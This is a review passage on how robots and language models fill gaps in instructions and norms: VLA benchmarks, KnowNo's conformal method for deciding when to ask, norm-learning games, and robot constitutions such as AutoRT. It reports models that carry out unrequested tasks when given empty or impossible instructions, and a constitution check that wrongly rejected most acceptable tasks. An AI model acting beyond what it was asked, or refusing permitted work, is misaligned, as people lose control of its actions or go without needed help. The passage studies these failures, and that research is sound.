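Language models could soon generalise from a few cases. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, wanted a robot to put things away where a particular person likes them. They gave a language model a handful of that person's choices and had it summarise them as a rule. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey, reproduces an example in which a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The language model's summary is that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet. The robot can then put a cream jumper in the drawer without being told where it goes. In real-world tests, the robot successfully put away 85.0% of the objects.

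The four garments also fit other rules, such as one about yellow and white clothes only. The language model's guess that lightness matters is sensible, presumably because people often sort clothes that way and write about it. But the lightness rule still doesn't determine where a bright red shirt goes.

The same method could help with "be quiet". If staff showed the robot that they switch off the vacuum cleaner and the radio near a sleeping resident but leave the lamp and the heater on, a language model might conclude that the robot should switch off noisy devices. That rule would be useful, but it wouldn't cover the clatter of the trays, which aren't devices. A robot that has to stay quiet needs a rule without gaps, whereas a tidying robot only has to find one good place for each object and does little harm if it puts a sock in the wrong drawer.

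### Vague commands to newer robots

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. There is no planner or list of rules in between, so the model also determines the form of the action.

In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how well such models perform when an instruction leaves things out. They first asked 50 people to watch demonstrations of 15 tasks and write the instruction they would give another person. For tasks with one step, the instructions averaged 9.1 words. For tasks with three or more, they averaged 15.8 words, but people spelled out only about a fifth of the steps separately. For example, they might ask someone to put all the yellow objects in one bin rather than name each object.

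Xu and Wu then gave three models differently worded instructions for 120 simulated tasks. The strongest, π0.5, performed as follows when the instruction dealt with each step separately:

| What the instruction stated | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Action, object and destination | "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl" | 38.0% |
| The same, but with descriptions that the robot must match to the scene | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 35.2% |
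| The desired outcome | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 33.5% |
| The action, without the object or destination | | 26.9% |
| Only the purpose | "I want to clear the table" | 22.8% |

Stating an outcome instead of an act made fairly little difference, perhaps because most of these outcomes allow only one sensible act. Leaving out the object and destination was worse, and stating only the purpose was worse still. Grouping several steps under one phrase also lowered performance by 7.6 percentage points on the tasks where this was possible. People group steps more often as tasks get longer, which is when the models depend most on explicit steps.

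But even with complete instructions, π0.5 failed at more than 60% of the tasks, so much of its difficulty is in carrying out instructions rather than filling their gaps. All three models also did better when given the same steps one at a time, although this added no information. Too much detail can also hurt. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* describes a small test with an apple and a pan in which π0.5 did worse with both a vague instruction and an overly detailed one.

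The 120 tasks come from *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), which points out a limitation of success rates that matters a great deal for norms. A run counts as successful if the objects end up in the right places, and in one successful run the robot had also grabbed an object it had no reason to touch. A robot that cleared the trays silently would therefore get the same score as one that woke everyone on the corridor.

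### When the scene outweighs the words

Tests on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, seem at first to contradict each other about whether instructions affect what models do. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to ignore their instructions completely. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model that received "xxx" in place of an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket still went for the salad dressing. But *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that π0.5 turned on a stove every time for "switch on the stove" and only 2% of the time for "switch on the hot plate". *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that models succeed at 97–99% of one group of LIBERO tasks with the standard wording, but at between 46% and 76% when the instructions are paraphrased.

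The most likely explanation is that the models use the instruction mainly when the scene doesn't already suggest a task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested π0.5 with no instruction. The model succeeded in 31.6% of runs where the scene gave clear clues to the task, but in only 5.8% where the scene fitted several tasks. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same pattern when an older model, π0, received only a generic command such as "do something". π0 succeeded 43.4% of the time when the scene gave clear clues and 2.2% when the scene fitted several tasks. In such ambiguous scenes, the model depends on the instruction, and unfamiliar wording can cause mistakes.

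The scene can override even a clear instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), researchers changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach, but the models mostly still went for the original one. LIBERO may exaggerate this tendency. Yang and colleagues note that it often uses nearly identical scenes for training and testing, which rewards memorising.

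Rewording an instruction can help a robot with unfamiliar phrases. Watts and Cui had a language model rewrite each instruction according to rules about which phrasings work, which raised π0.5's success on familiar tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%. Rewording is less likely to help with norms, which often require a robot to do something other than what the scene suggests. For example, a dirty corridor and a vacuum cleaner suggest vacuuming, regardless of what the nurse has said about Ada.

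### Doing it gently

The nurse's norm also affects how the robot does the chores it may continue. It can keep collecting trays if it puts them down softly. *TempoBridge* (2026) explains that in current vision-language-action models, language specifies what to achieve, while speed and caution depend on the demonstrations the model learned from. A robot that learned to stack trays from people working briskly in a laboratory will probably stack them just as briskly outside Ada's room.

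*TempoBridge* proposes a partial remedy that picks up words about tempo from the instruction and adjusts the robot's movements to match, without any new demonstrations. Han, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVLA*, built new training data instead. Their examples include putting a bottle on a cabinet with its label facing front, back or to one side, where the goal stays the same but each version needs different movements. Their model learns one representation for the goal and another for the way of carrying it out, and they report that it follows such details much more reliably, both in simulation and on a real robot. Both methods still need someone to say how the action should be done. If the instruction is only "be quiet", something else has to work out that slower movements make less noise.

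### Doing nothing

Sometimes a robot should do nothing, but current models often act anyway. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as turning on the stove or opening a drawer. With an empty instruction, all six started moving in every one of 200 runs. Five of them completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs, depending on the model.

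The two models tested on impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese", also moved every time, and they completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0% of runs. Jang and colleagues trace the problem to training. Every example pairs an input with a movement, and some datasets leave out the moments when the robot is still, so the models have never had to learn to wait.

They then tried three remedies. The simplest was to put the words "if no task is given do not move" before each instruction, in the same form as a prohibition with a stated context. This didn't keep any of the six models still, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before. The models seem to have used the sentence as a clue about which task to do, though the researchers tried only one wording and another might work better.

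The second remedy was to train the model further on examples of holding still. Afterwards, the model no longer completed tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless, though its arm often drifted. It still moved every time an instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there.

The third was a separate program that compares the first movements the model proposes for the given instruction with those it proposes for an empty one. If they are nearly the same, the program holds the arm still. For five of the six models, it held the arm still in at least 96% of runs with empty or meaningless instructions and rarely blocked a real one. For the sixth, π0.5, it blocked 22% of real instructions.

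That program can detect when an instruction is missing, but not when a norm forbids following an instruction. "Vacuum the corridor" is a clear instruction, so the robot would start vacuuming outside Ada's room. A care home would need a further check with access to the norm and what the robot knows about Ada. Such a check could cut the power to the vacuum cleaner, but it couldn't make the robot put the trays down more gently.

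## When should a robot ask, and how do people teach it?

When a nurse in the corridor doesn't say whether to move the vacuum cleaner or switch it off, the obvious solution is for the robot to ask her, since she could answer in a few words. But the robots described so far ask at poor moments. One asked what a handle was only after it had failed to pick up the knife, and Pepper chose its yes-or-no questions at random. A robot would be more useful if it asked before acting, and only when it had good reason to doubt what to do.

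### Asking when more than one action looks right

It is hard to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a person for help, because the model can be confident when it is wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for deciding this, called KnowNo. In the paper's main example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

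KnowNo works in four steps:

1. The language model receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and proposes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that action. Using letters avoids a distortion, because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.
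3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a program's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen frequency. People first collect N example situations and mark the correct option in each. Write f(x, y) for the model's confidence in option y in situation x. Each example then gets the score

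κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct option. A high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer. If ε is the share of mistakes that people will accept, q is the kth smallest score, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean "round up". In a new situation x, the program keeps the options

C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q}

and the chance that the correct option is among them is at least 1 − ε.

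Suppose care-home staff mark nine examples, and the model's confidence in the right option is 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The staff accept one mistake in five, so ε is 0.2 and k is 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.70, so the confidence threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. The robot is now vacuuming outside Ada's room.

| Option | Confidence when Ada is asleep | Confidence when her door is shut |
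|---|---|---|
| A: vacuum another corridor | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| B: switch off and wait | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| C: carry on at low power | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| D: carry on as before | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| E: something else | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When Ada is asleep, only A passes, so the robot goes to another corridor. When the door is shut, A and B both pass and the robot asks. If the staff accepted only one mistake in ten, k would be 9 and the threshold would drop to 0.10, so the robot would ask in both cases. Nine examples can't support a smaller ε, because k would be 10 and there is no tenth score. The robot would then have to ask every time.

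The guarantee assumes that the new situation comes from the same source as the nine examples. The right option's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. It misses the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which happens at most two times in ten.

This argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model just makes the robot ask more questions. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it favoured options D and E whatever they were. Its plans still met the target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L, the Google model they mainly used.

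The basic guarantee also holds only on average across possible example sets, so an unlucky set could do worse. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold to be 99% sure of reaching the target with their particular set. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for tasks with a single decision. For longer tasks, where each action changes what the robot faces next, they treated the whole sequence as one example and scored it by the step where the robot was least confident.

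### The price of a question

Two tests on real robots show the benefit of asking questions. In the first, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but the language model had information about only some of them. In the second, a mobile robot worked at an office kitchen counter. The comparison method adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a set level.

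| Test and method | Tasks completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, comparison method | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, comparison method | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 51% | never |

Human help roughly doubled the robot's success at sorting. But KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of the trials, and a nurse interrupted that often might find it easier to do the vacuuming herself. The researchers deliberately chose unclear tasks, so a robot would probably ask fewer questions on an ordinary day.

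KnowNo keeps the number of options small, which isn't the same as keeping interruptions rare, since a choice between two options interrupts the nurse just as a choice between four does. It also counts every mistake equally. In the earlier example of Ada and the trolley, disturbing her was five times as bad as being quiet for no reason. If p is the probability that she is resting, the robot's best choice without asking has an expected cost of

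min(5p, 1 − p)

A robot should ask a question with a reliable answer if the loss from asking is smaller than the expected loss from acting without asking. That expected loss is 0.59 at p = 0.41 and 0.20 at p = 0.04. If interrupting a nurse counts as a loss of 0.3, the robot should ask in the first case and go ahead without asking in the second. The loss from asking also depends on how the robot asks. For example, asking aloud outside Ada's door whether to be quiet makes the noise that the question was meant to prevent.

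A badly framed question can do a different kind of harm. Jackson shows that when robots ask for clarification without moral reasoning, their questions can carry unintended implications that weaken people's application of moral norms. Suppose a visitor tells the robot to throw away a resident's pills and it asks, "The white ones or the blue ones?" The question suggests that throwing away either would be acceptable. Jackson presents an algorithm to prevent this. In the care home, the robot should at least check whether it may act on any of the possible interpretations before it asks which one the visitor meant.

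### When new situations differ

KnowNo's guarantee depends on new situations resembling the examples. If staff collect their examples during a quiet week and the home then opens a dementia ward, the guarantee no longer holds, and the robot can't detect this from the calculation.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average across all cases. A robot allowed to be wrong 15% of the time could be right about every resident in bed and wrong about everyone who dozes in an armchair, as long as the armchair cases make up less than 15% of the total. This is a serious limitation for norms because their exceptions are usually rare, so a robot could meet its target and still mishandle all of them. Staff could reduce the problem by setting a separate threshold for each kind of situation, but they would have to think of the kinds in advance and have enough examples of each.

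### Inferring instead of asking

Some gaps don't need a question because the speaker's goal fills them. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, built an agent that uses Grice's principles to decide whether to infer or ask. (Their "Gricean norms" are these rules of conversation, not norms that the agent learns from its user.) The agent runs on GPT-4 and helps a person reach a gem behind locked doors in a simple grid world. It sorts unclear instructions into four kinds:

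| Problem | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | "Can you pass me the red keys?", without a number | Infers the missing detail |
| Invalid | A request for a green key when there isn't one | Asks, and offers alternatives |
| Irrelevant | "Can you dance?" | Asks |
| Ambiguous | "Unlock a red door", when there are two identical ones | Asks which |

In the first example, the grid contains three red keys, and two red doors stand between the person and the gem. The agent infers that the person needs two keys, so it fetches the nearest two. A version without the Gricean rules fetches only one.

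The last row is another missing detail rather than an ambiguity. The goal determines how many keys to bring but not which door to open, so a robot should infer a missing detail when the purpose of the instruction settles it, and ask when it doesn't. If the nurse has explained that her norm is meant to let people sleep, the robot needn't ask whether it covers the vacuum cleaner, but it would have to ask whether she minds it working in the next corridor.

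Across 55 instructions, the agent with the Gricean rules got 95% of its actions right, compared with 75% without them. It also identified the kind of instruction correctly 95% of the time. But only five instructions were incomplete, and the agent mislabelled three clear ones as incomplete. One of the researchers scored the answers. The task also made inference unusually easy because every relevant instruction served a single known goal, whereas a care-home robot has to work out which of many goals the nurse has in mind.

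Neither method helps much when an instruction doesn't look incomplete, as with the night nurse's "Don't vacuum in the corridor".

### Starting from the community's norms

Collecting a community's norms before the robot arrives is one way to reduce the number of questions it has to ask. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) proposed a procedure for this and tested its first stage in two studies.

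In the first study, 80 online participants each saw four pictures from a set of eight, which included a library, a restaurant and a cave. They had up to 60 seconds per picture to type either what people are supposed to do there or what they aren't allowed to do, depending on the condition. They produced between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene, with fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. The researchers took the ten most common norms of each kind for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, compared with 95% in the 2019 paper. Only 37 of the 80 prohibitions were that specific, so a robot that mistakes one scene for another is less likely to end up with the wrong prohibitions than the wrong prescriptions.

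In the second study, 100 people saw a scene with 14 actions, half from that scene's own list and half from other scenes, and said whether each was prescribed or prohibited there. They recognised the scene's own prescriptions more than 90% of the time, but also accepted about half of those from other scenes. Some of these may have applied, and earlier participants may have left them out because they were obvious. People may also tend to agree with any plausible rule they are shown. If so, Pepper's yes-or-no questions would pick up norms that nobody would have mentioned unprompted, and the resulting list may be too long. Lists that people write themselves will probably be too short.

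Malle and colleagues intend the collected norms only as a starting point, and would add others from training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. Users then refine them in what the researchers call a Norm Learning Game. A person might tell a simulated nursing robot that it is at the front desk and has to take Ms Jones her medication. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the person corrects it. The researchers list three mistakes that it can make:

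- It has the wrong context, so the teacher names the right one and perhaps points out the features that identify it.
- It lacks a norm, so the teacher adds one, such as asking the chief physician's permission before picking up pain medication.
- It has the wrong strength for a norm, so the teacher explains which action matters more.

This gives the robot practice with prohibitions, which are hard to learn by watching because people in a well-behaved community seldom break them. The robot can also learn exceptions as norms for narrower contexts. For example, it might first learn to be quiet in a patient's room, then learn to answer if the patient asks a question and to announce itself when it brings medicine.

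However, the first version of the game leaves out much of what makes the nurse's norm difficult. The teacher tells the robot where it is, so the robot doesn't have to recognise the context. Its actions come from a limited menu, and none of the three corrections changes how it performs them. A teacher could add "announce yourself" to the norms for Ada's room but couldn't teach the robot to do it softly unless the menu already had a soft version. As of 2020, Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the full procedure.

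### Instructing and evaluating

When people can choose how to teach a robot, most mix methods. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle had participants teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. At each point, participants could instruct the robot or evaluate the action it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. Their choices depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much it seemed to have learned. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, by Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, reports that Chi and Malle had found much the same in earlier studies. Chi and Malle's 2023 conference poster, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, adds that people's growing trust in the robot affects which method they choose.

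A robot that could learn only from instructions would therefore waste part of what most people tell it. Hsiung and colleagues built a learner that accepts both. It has to cross a grid of 50 coloured squares, reach a goal and avoid the colours that stand for prohibited rooms. The learner gives each colour a weight for how good or bad it is. From these weights it calculates π(a | s), the probability that it takes action a in square s. The two kinds of teaching change the weights in different ways:

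- If the teacher instructs it to take action a*, the learner adjusts its weights to raise π(a* | s).
- If the teacher gives action a the score f, the learner adjusts its weights to reduce −f · log π(a | s). A positive score makes the action more probable and a negative score makes it less probable.

Suppose the robot is equally likely to go in any of four directions. The instruction "go left" tells it which way to go. A bad score for going right makes that direction less likely, but doesn't show which of the other three is best. However, "go left" doesn't show whether going straight would also have been acceptable.

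The teachers in this experiment were programs. The learner did well with a mixture of instruction and evaluation, and a split of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation seemed to be the best compromise. More instruction tended to prevent norm violations, while more evaluation tended to help the robot reach its goal.

One kind of simulated teacher scored the long-term results of the robot's current way of behaving, but the robot treated each score as feedback on its latest action. Depending on how far ahead it planned, the robot either reached the goal but broke many norms, or followed the norms but rarely reached the goal. Similarly, if a nurse said "well done" at the end of a shift while a care-home robot was blocking a doorway, the robot could take this as praise for blocking it.

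### Does evaluation fill the gaps?

An evaluation comes with details that an instruction leaves out, because it concerns something the robot has done in a particular place. If the nurse says "no" to the robot outside Ada's room, she is reacting to this vacuum cleaner at this volume, at ten past two, with Ada asleep. The robot doesn't have to guess whether the context applies or how the action was performed.

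But the robot has to guess whether she objected to the noise, the hour or the cable across the door. An evaluation applies to the whole situation without singling out any feature. An instruction names a few features and leaves the rest open, so the two work well together. "Be quiet when a resident is resting" directs the robot's attention to noise and rest, and repeated evaluations can then show how much noise is too much and whether sitting in an armchair counts as resting.

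The experiments don't test this, because Hsiung and colleagues told their robot in advance that colour was the feature that mattered. The robot only had to learn which colours were bad. In a follow-up by the same four researchers, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), the robot learned faster and better when teachers could give feedback about whole rooms rather than about how to move through each one. Feedback such as "the kitchen is off limits" is close to stating a norm, so this result also suggests that evaluating single actions is a slow way to convey a general rule.

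People may supply some of the missing boundaries without being asked. In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021) watched ten people teach a simulated robot to build two kinds of wall from toy blocks. The participants knew that one of the researchers was playing the robot. After building a blue wall and naming it, one teacher scattered the blocks and said, "This is not a blue wall." Another, who had used only cubes, added a cylinder and explained that some blocks aren't cubes. A nurse might point to someone reading in the lounge and say that this doesn't count as resting. This is encouraging because people leave so much out of a single instruction, but a study of ten people teaching a researcher about coloured blocks is weak evidence about how nurses would teach norms.

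Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) found that untrained teachers fell short of a theoretically optimal teacher in several ways. People taught much faster when they used the optimal strategy, though some parts of it came more naturally than others. A robot could help by asking for the kind of example it needs, such as one of a resident who is lying down but not resting.

Most residents and visitors will never set out to teach the robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, expect people to supervise and correct robots more often than they teach them directly. If they are right, robots will have to learn norms mostly from evaluation, in the form of people telling them to stop.

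### Wrong answers and missing questions

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people answer correctly. Suppose a robot aims for 85% success, asks in 67% of cases, and gets a wrong answer to one question in ten. Its success rate could then fall to about 78%. A person may answer wrongly because they misheard the question, or because they are a visitor who wants the robot to do something that staff would forbid.

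When a robot asks about a norm, a person may correctly describe their own wishes but not the community's. If the robot asks whoever is nearest, the night nurse and the day nurse may give it different rules. Hsiung and colleagues leave such disagreements for future work and suggest that the robot might ask the people concerned to resolve them. Malle and colleagues would have the robot look for inconsistencies across all its teachers and report them so that the community can discuss them. That seems better than following the most recent answer, though it takes more of the staff's time.

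People can also lose patience with a robot's questions. In Ramaraj's *Analyzing people's complex task teaching process to a robot*, one participant complained that the robot "just keeps asking for the next goal or sub task", even though the participant felt the request was clear. Other participants had trouble because they didn't know what the robot could do or perceive, but they stayed motivated and found ways to recover from failures.

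Teaching can make people trust a robot more than they should. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned participants either to teach a virtual robot in a healthcare setting or to supervise it. Over 15 trials the robot went from making many mistakes to making almost none. Compared with supervisors, teachers lost less trust early on, trusted the robot more with additional tasks, and took more of the credit for its improvement. But the experimenters controlled the robot's performance, so the teachers seem to have taken credit for progress they hadn't caused. In a care home, a nurse who had spent a week teaching a robot might be too ready to leave it alone with the residents.

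The hardest case is a robot that has misread the situation without any sign of the mistake. KnowNo's language model works from a written description of the scene, and Ren and colleagues say the main limitation of their guarantee is that it assumes this description is right. If the robot's camera misses Ada asleep in her armchair, the model will be given a description of an empty room. The model will then assign very high confidence to vacuuming, so only that option will pass the threshold and the robot won't ask.

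Staff could include such errors in the calibration examples by using the robot's own descriptions and marking what it should have done. This would restore the guarantee for similar errors. But each confident mistake among the examples has a score near 1, so if there are more of them than ε allows, the threshold falls almost to zero and the robot asks about nearly everything.

Evaluation has an important advantage because the robot doesn't have to suspect a problem first. A passing nurse who sees it vacuuming beside Ada can tell it to stop. But somebody has to be watching, and the correction comes only after the robot has made the mistake.

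A teacher can also look for misunderstandings in advance. The people in the block-building study often tested their learner, for example by building a wall and asking whether it was one. In the Norm Learning Game, a nurse could tell the robot that Ada is asleep in the lounge and ask what it would do with the vacuum cleaner. If it proposed to start vacuuming, she would know that its idea of resting covered only people in bed. But because she would be describing the scene in words, she couldn't learn from this test that the robot's camera overlooks people in armchairs. She would have to show the robot someone in an armchair, either in the virtual-reality version of the game that Malle and colleagues were developing or in the lounge itself.

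## Can language models supply what written rules leave out?

Other people have often written down the background that a speaker leaves out, for instance in training manuals for care assistants, complaints from relatives and advice columns about noisy neighbours. A language model has learned from a great deal of this writing, so it may be able to supply a likely version of that background.

Language models can fill some gaps in written rules better than others. Many texts describe waking people in a fire, but none mentions that Ada has asked for a wake-up call at three, or that the staff of this home don't mind a vacuum cleaner on low power.

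Even when many texts cover what a rule leaves out, the most likely completion may be wrong for a particular home. Suppose, for illustration, that "be quiet" rules out low-power vacuuming in 70% of care homes and allows it in the rest. A model based only on this proportion would choose the majority reading and be wrong every day in the other 30%. One sentence from the staff of those homes would correct the error, but more information about care homes in general would not.

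Developers have therefore tried writing rules that state what matters and having a language model apply them to each situation. A robot constitution is a set of such rules that the model uses to choose or check a robot's actions.

### A constitution for office robots

In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) gave a language model to a fleet of robots at Google DeepMind that collected training data by trying out tasks in offices, kitchens and cafeterias. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts, with each person supervising three to five robots at a time.

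At each stop, a vision-language model described the scene and listed objects in it. A language model then proposed tasks using this description and the constitution. Given a second prompt, a language model checked each task against the constitution and either chose a way to carry it out or gave a reason for rejecting it. This self-check borrows from Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises its own answers using written principles.

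The constitution had three main kinds of rule:

- Foundational rules adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and covered how robots should treat people.
- Safety rules discouraged tasks that involved people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment.
- Embodiment rules described the robot's limits, such as its maximum load and its single arm.

Another slot held an optional command from a person, such as a request to collect gardening tasks. The embodiment rules are preconditions written as rules. They aren't norms in the sense of Malle and colleagues, because people in an office don't demand, for example, that a robot have only one arm.

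To test the constitution, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. They compared three prompts for proposing tasks. One asked for unsafe tasks, one contained no rules, and one contained the constitution. Each prompt produced about 50 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that were safe and feasible after each kind of check.

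| Check | Prompt asking for unsafe tasks | Prompt without rules | Prompt with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 27% | 18% | 70% |
| Check without rules | 26% | 15% | 67% |
| Check with the constitution | 87% | 57% | 83% |

The middle column suggests that a language model won't reliably supply the missing norms unprompted. Without rules, only 9 of the model's 50 proposals were acceptable, no better than when the prompt asked for unsafe tasks. The model had surely learned that knives are sharp and that people don't like being grabbed by robots, but it used that knowledge much more when given a few written rules. This fits the later finding that models follow far more norms when something in the prompt makes those norms relevant.

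The constitution was less effective as a second check when the prompt for proposing tasks already included it. The check caught 34 of the 36 unsafe tasks proposed when the prompt asked for unsafe ones, but only about two-thirds of the 15 proposed when the prompt contained the constitution. Those 15 were probably less obviously unsafe. If a model misreads a rule when proposing a task, a similar model may well misread it again when checking the task.

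The check was also weaker in ordinary scenes. Across 64 of them, the model proposed 259 tasks, and people judged 31 of these unsuitable. The check rejected 17 of the 31 and let 14 through. It also rejected 28 suitable tasks, so most of its 45 rejections were wrong. All 14 misses occurred when a person was to steer the robot and the prompt demanded varied tasks. The human operators then refused to do those 14 tasks.

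Ahn and colleagues consider it better to reject an acceptable task than to accept an unacceptable one, which makes sense for robots collecting data because they can always try another task. A care-home robot that rejected 28 acceptable tasks might leave a resident without her medicine. A care-home robot also couldn't work under a rule against interacting with people. The AutoRT rules need relatively little interpretation because they exclude most situations where they would be hard to interpret.

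### Rules written from accidents

People wrote the AutoRT constitution, but in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models write the rules from real-world data, including images of scenes and hospital injury reports. For example, a report that someone tripped over a cable might lead to a rule against leaving cables across a walkway.

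A rule drawn from one accident can be too crude, so their method also amends rules automatically. A model imagines a situation in which following the rule would be a mistake, then rewrites the rule to handle it. In an invented care-home case, the process might go like this:

1. The rule is "Be quiet when a resident is resting."
2. The model imagines a fire and adds "unless there is a fire".
3. It imagines a resident choking and changes the exception to "unless someone is in danger".
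4. It imagines a resident who has asked for a wake-up call and adds "or the resident has asked to be woken".

Step 3 replaces a narrow exception with a broader one, while step 4 makes the list longer.

To compare constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains 500,000 situations and three million instructions. It tests how often a model's judgements about which behaviour is desirable and safe match people's. With the best generated constitution, they matched 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with rules written by people.

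The result probably arose partly because a model can go through far more accidents than a person would think of, and partly because the generated rules came from the same kinds of material as the test, which gave them an advantage. The 84.3% is also the best score among many constitutions, and picking the highest of many scores tends to overstate performance slightly.

The source material also limits which norms a constitution can contain. Injury reports cover falls, burns and poisonings, but not disturbances that injure no one, such as a vacuum cleaner waking someone or a robot entering without knocking. A constitution built from such reports would have many rules about hazards such as cables and few about quiet or privacy. A care home could also build a constitution from its own complaints book, but residents who can't or don't complain would have no influence on the rules.

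### Does amending a rule ever finish?

If McCarthy was right that somebody can always think of another condition, the list of exceptions has no end. Amending the rules can still be useful, because the residents care about how often the robot gets things wrong.

Suppose every exceptional case belongs to a numbered type, with the most common first, and type i makes up a share pᵢ of all exceptional cases. If each amendment correctly deals with the next type on the list, the share that remains after n amendments is

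R(n) = pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + pₙ₊₃ + …

If each type is half as common as the one before, ten amendments leave about 0.1% of exceptional cases uncovered. If the shares fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/i², ten amendments leave about 6% uncovered and a hundred leave about 0.6%. In both cases no finite list would be complete, but the errors shrink towards zero, so amendment could converge in the sense that matters.

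Three assumptions behind this calculation are doubtful. The first is that the model generates exceptions roughly in order of how common they are in the building. It will more likely generate the ones that people often write about. It may list fires, which are rare in care homes, before a resident who likes to hear the robot humming as she falls asleep, even though she may be there every night.

The second is that amendments don't introduce new mistakes. If the model adds "unless a resident is in distress", the robot may start talking to someone who is muttering in a dream. The obvious amendment to the queue norm that Awad and colleagues studied was too permissive in some cases and too strict in others.

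The third is that all errors matter equally. The last 0.6% might include the resident who is choking.

Broader exceptions such as "unless someone is in danger" make the list shorter, but they leave the model to decide what counts as danger. A short final list could therefore reflect either a good generalisation or a vague word that the model must still interpret. To tell which, researchers can compare the robot's decisions under the old and new wording with people's judgements on cases that weren't used to write the amendment. An amendment that doesn't improve the match should be dropped, even if it sounds sensible.

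### Applying a rule to what is in front of the robot

A well-written rule still has to be applied. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested whether models can do this in ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the first benchmark. In one part, the model receives a rule and a generated picture and has to point to the objects the robot may handle. For example, the rule may be that the robot can lift 10 kg with each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and can't lift anything heavier. The picture doesn't give the weights, so the model has to estimate them.

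An answer counts as a violation if the model places even one point on a forbidden object. Across 164 pairs of rules and pictures, models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Rules about the shape and type of the robot's gripper were among the hardest. One such rule is that the robot can't lift objects whose off-centre weight would immediately rotate them out of its grip. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of the time, all chose unsafe places to grasp.

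The same three models did much better when the danger was described in writing. Given short accounts based on real injuries, they identified the most likely kind of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They evidently had a lot of relevant knowledge, so much of the difficulty was in connecting a written rule to a particular object in a picture.

Sometimes the mistake was more basic. One rule forbids touching anything hot from friction, and the picture shows a climbing rope with a glowing, smoking section. When asked to point to the items that meet the constraint, a model pointed to the hot section because it had misread the request as asking for items that *violate* the rule. Better perception wouldn't have prevented this mistake, since the model had recognised that the rope was hot and why.

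Jindal and colleagues reduced such errors by training a robotics model on only 200 further examples, which taught it to list every object and mark each one as meeting or breaking the rule before answering. It then had fewer violations than any of the major models they tested, and its written reasoning was half as long. Letting models reason for longer also helped, especially the smaller ones, though it didn't always reduce violations for the GPT models.

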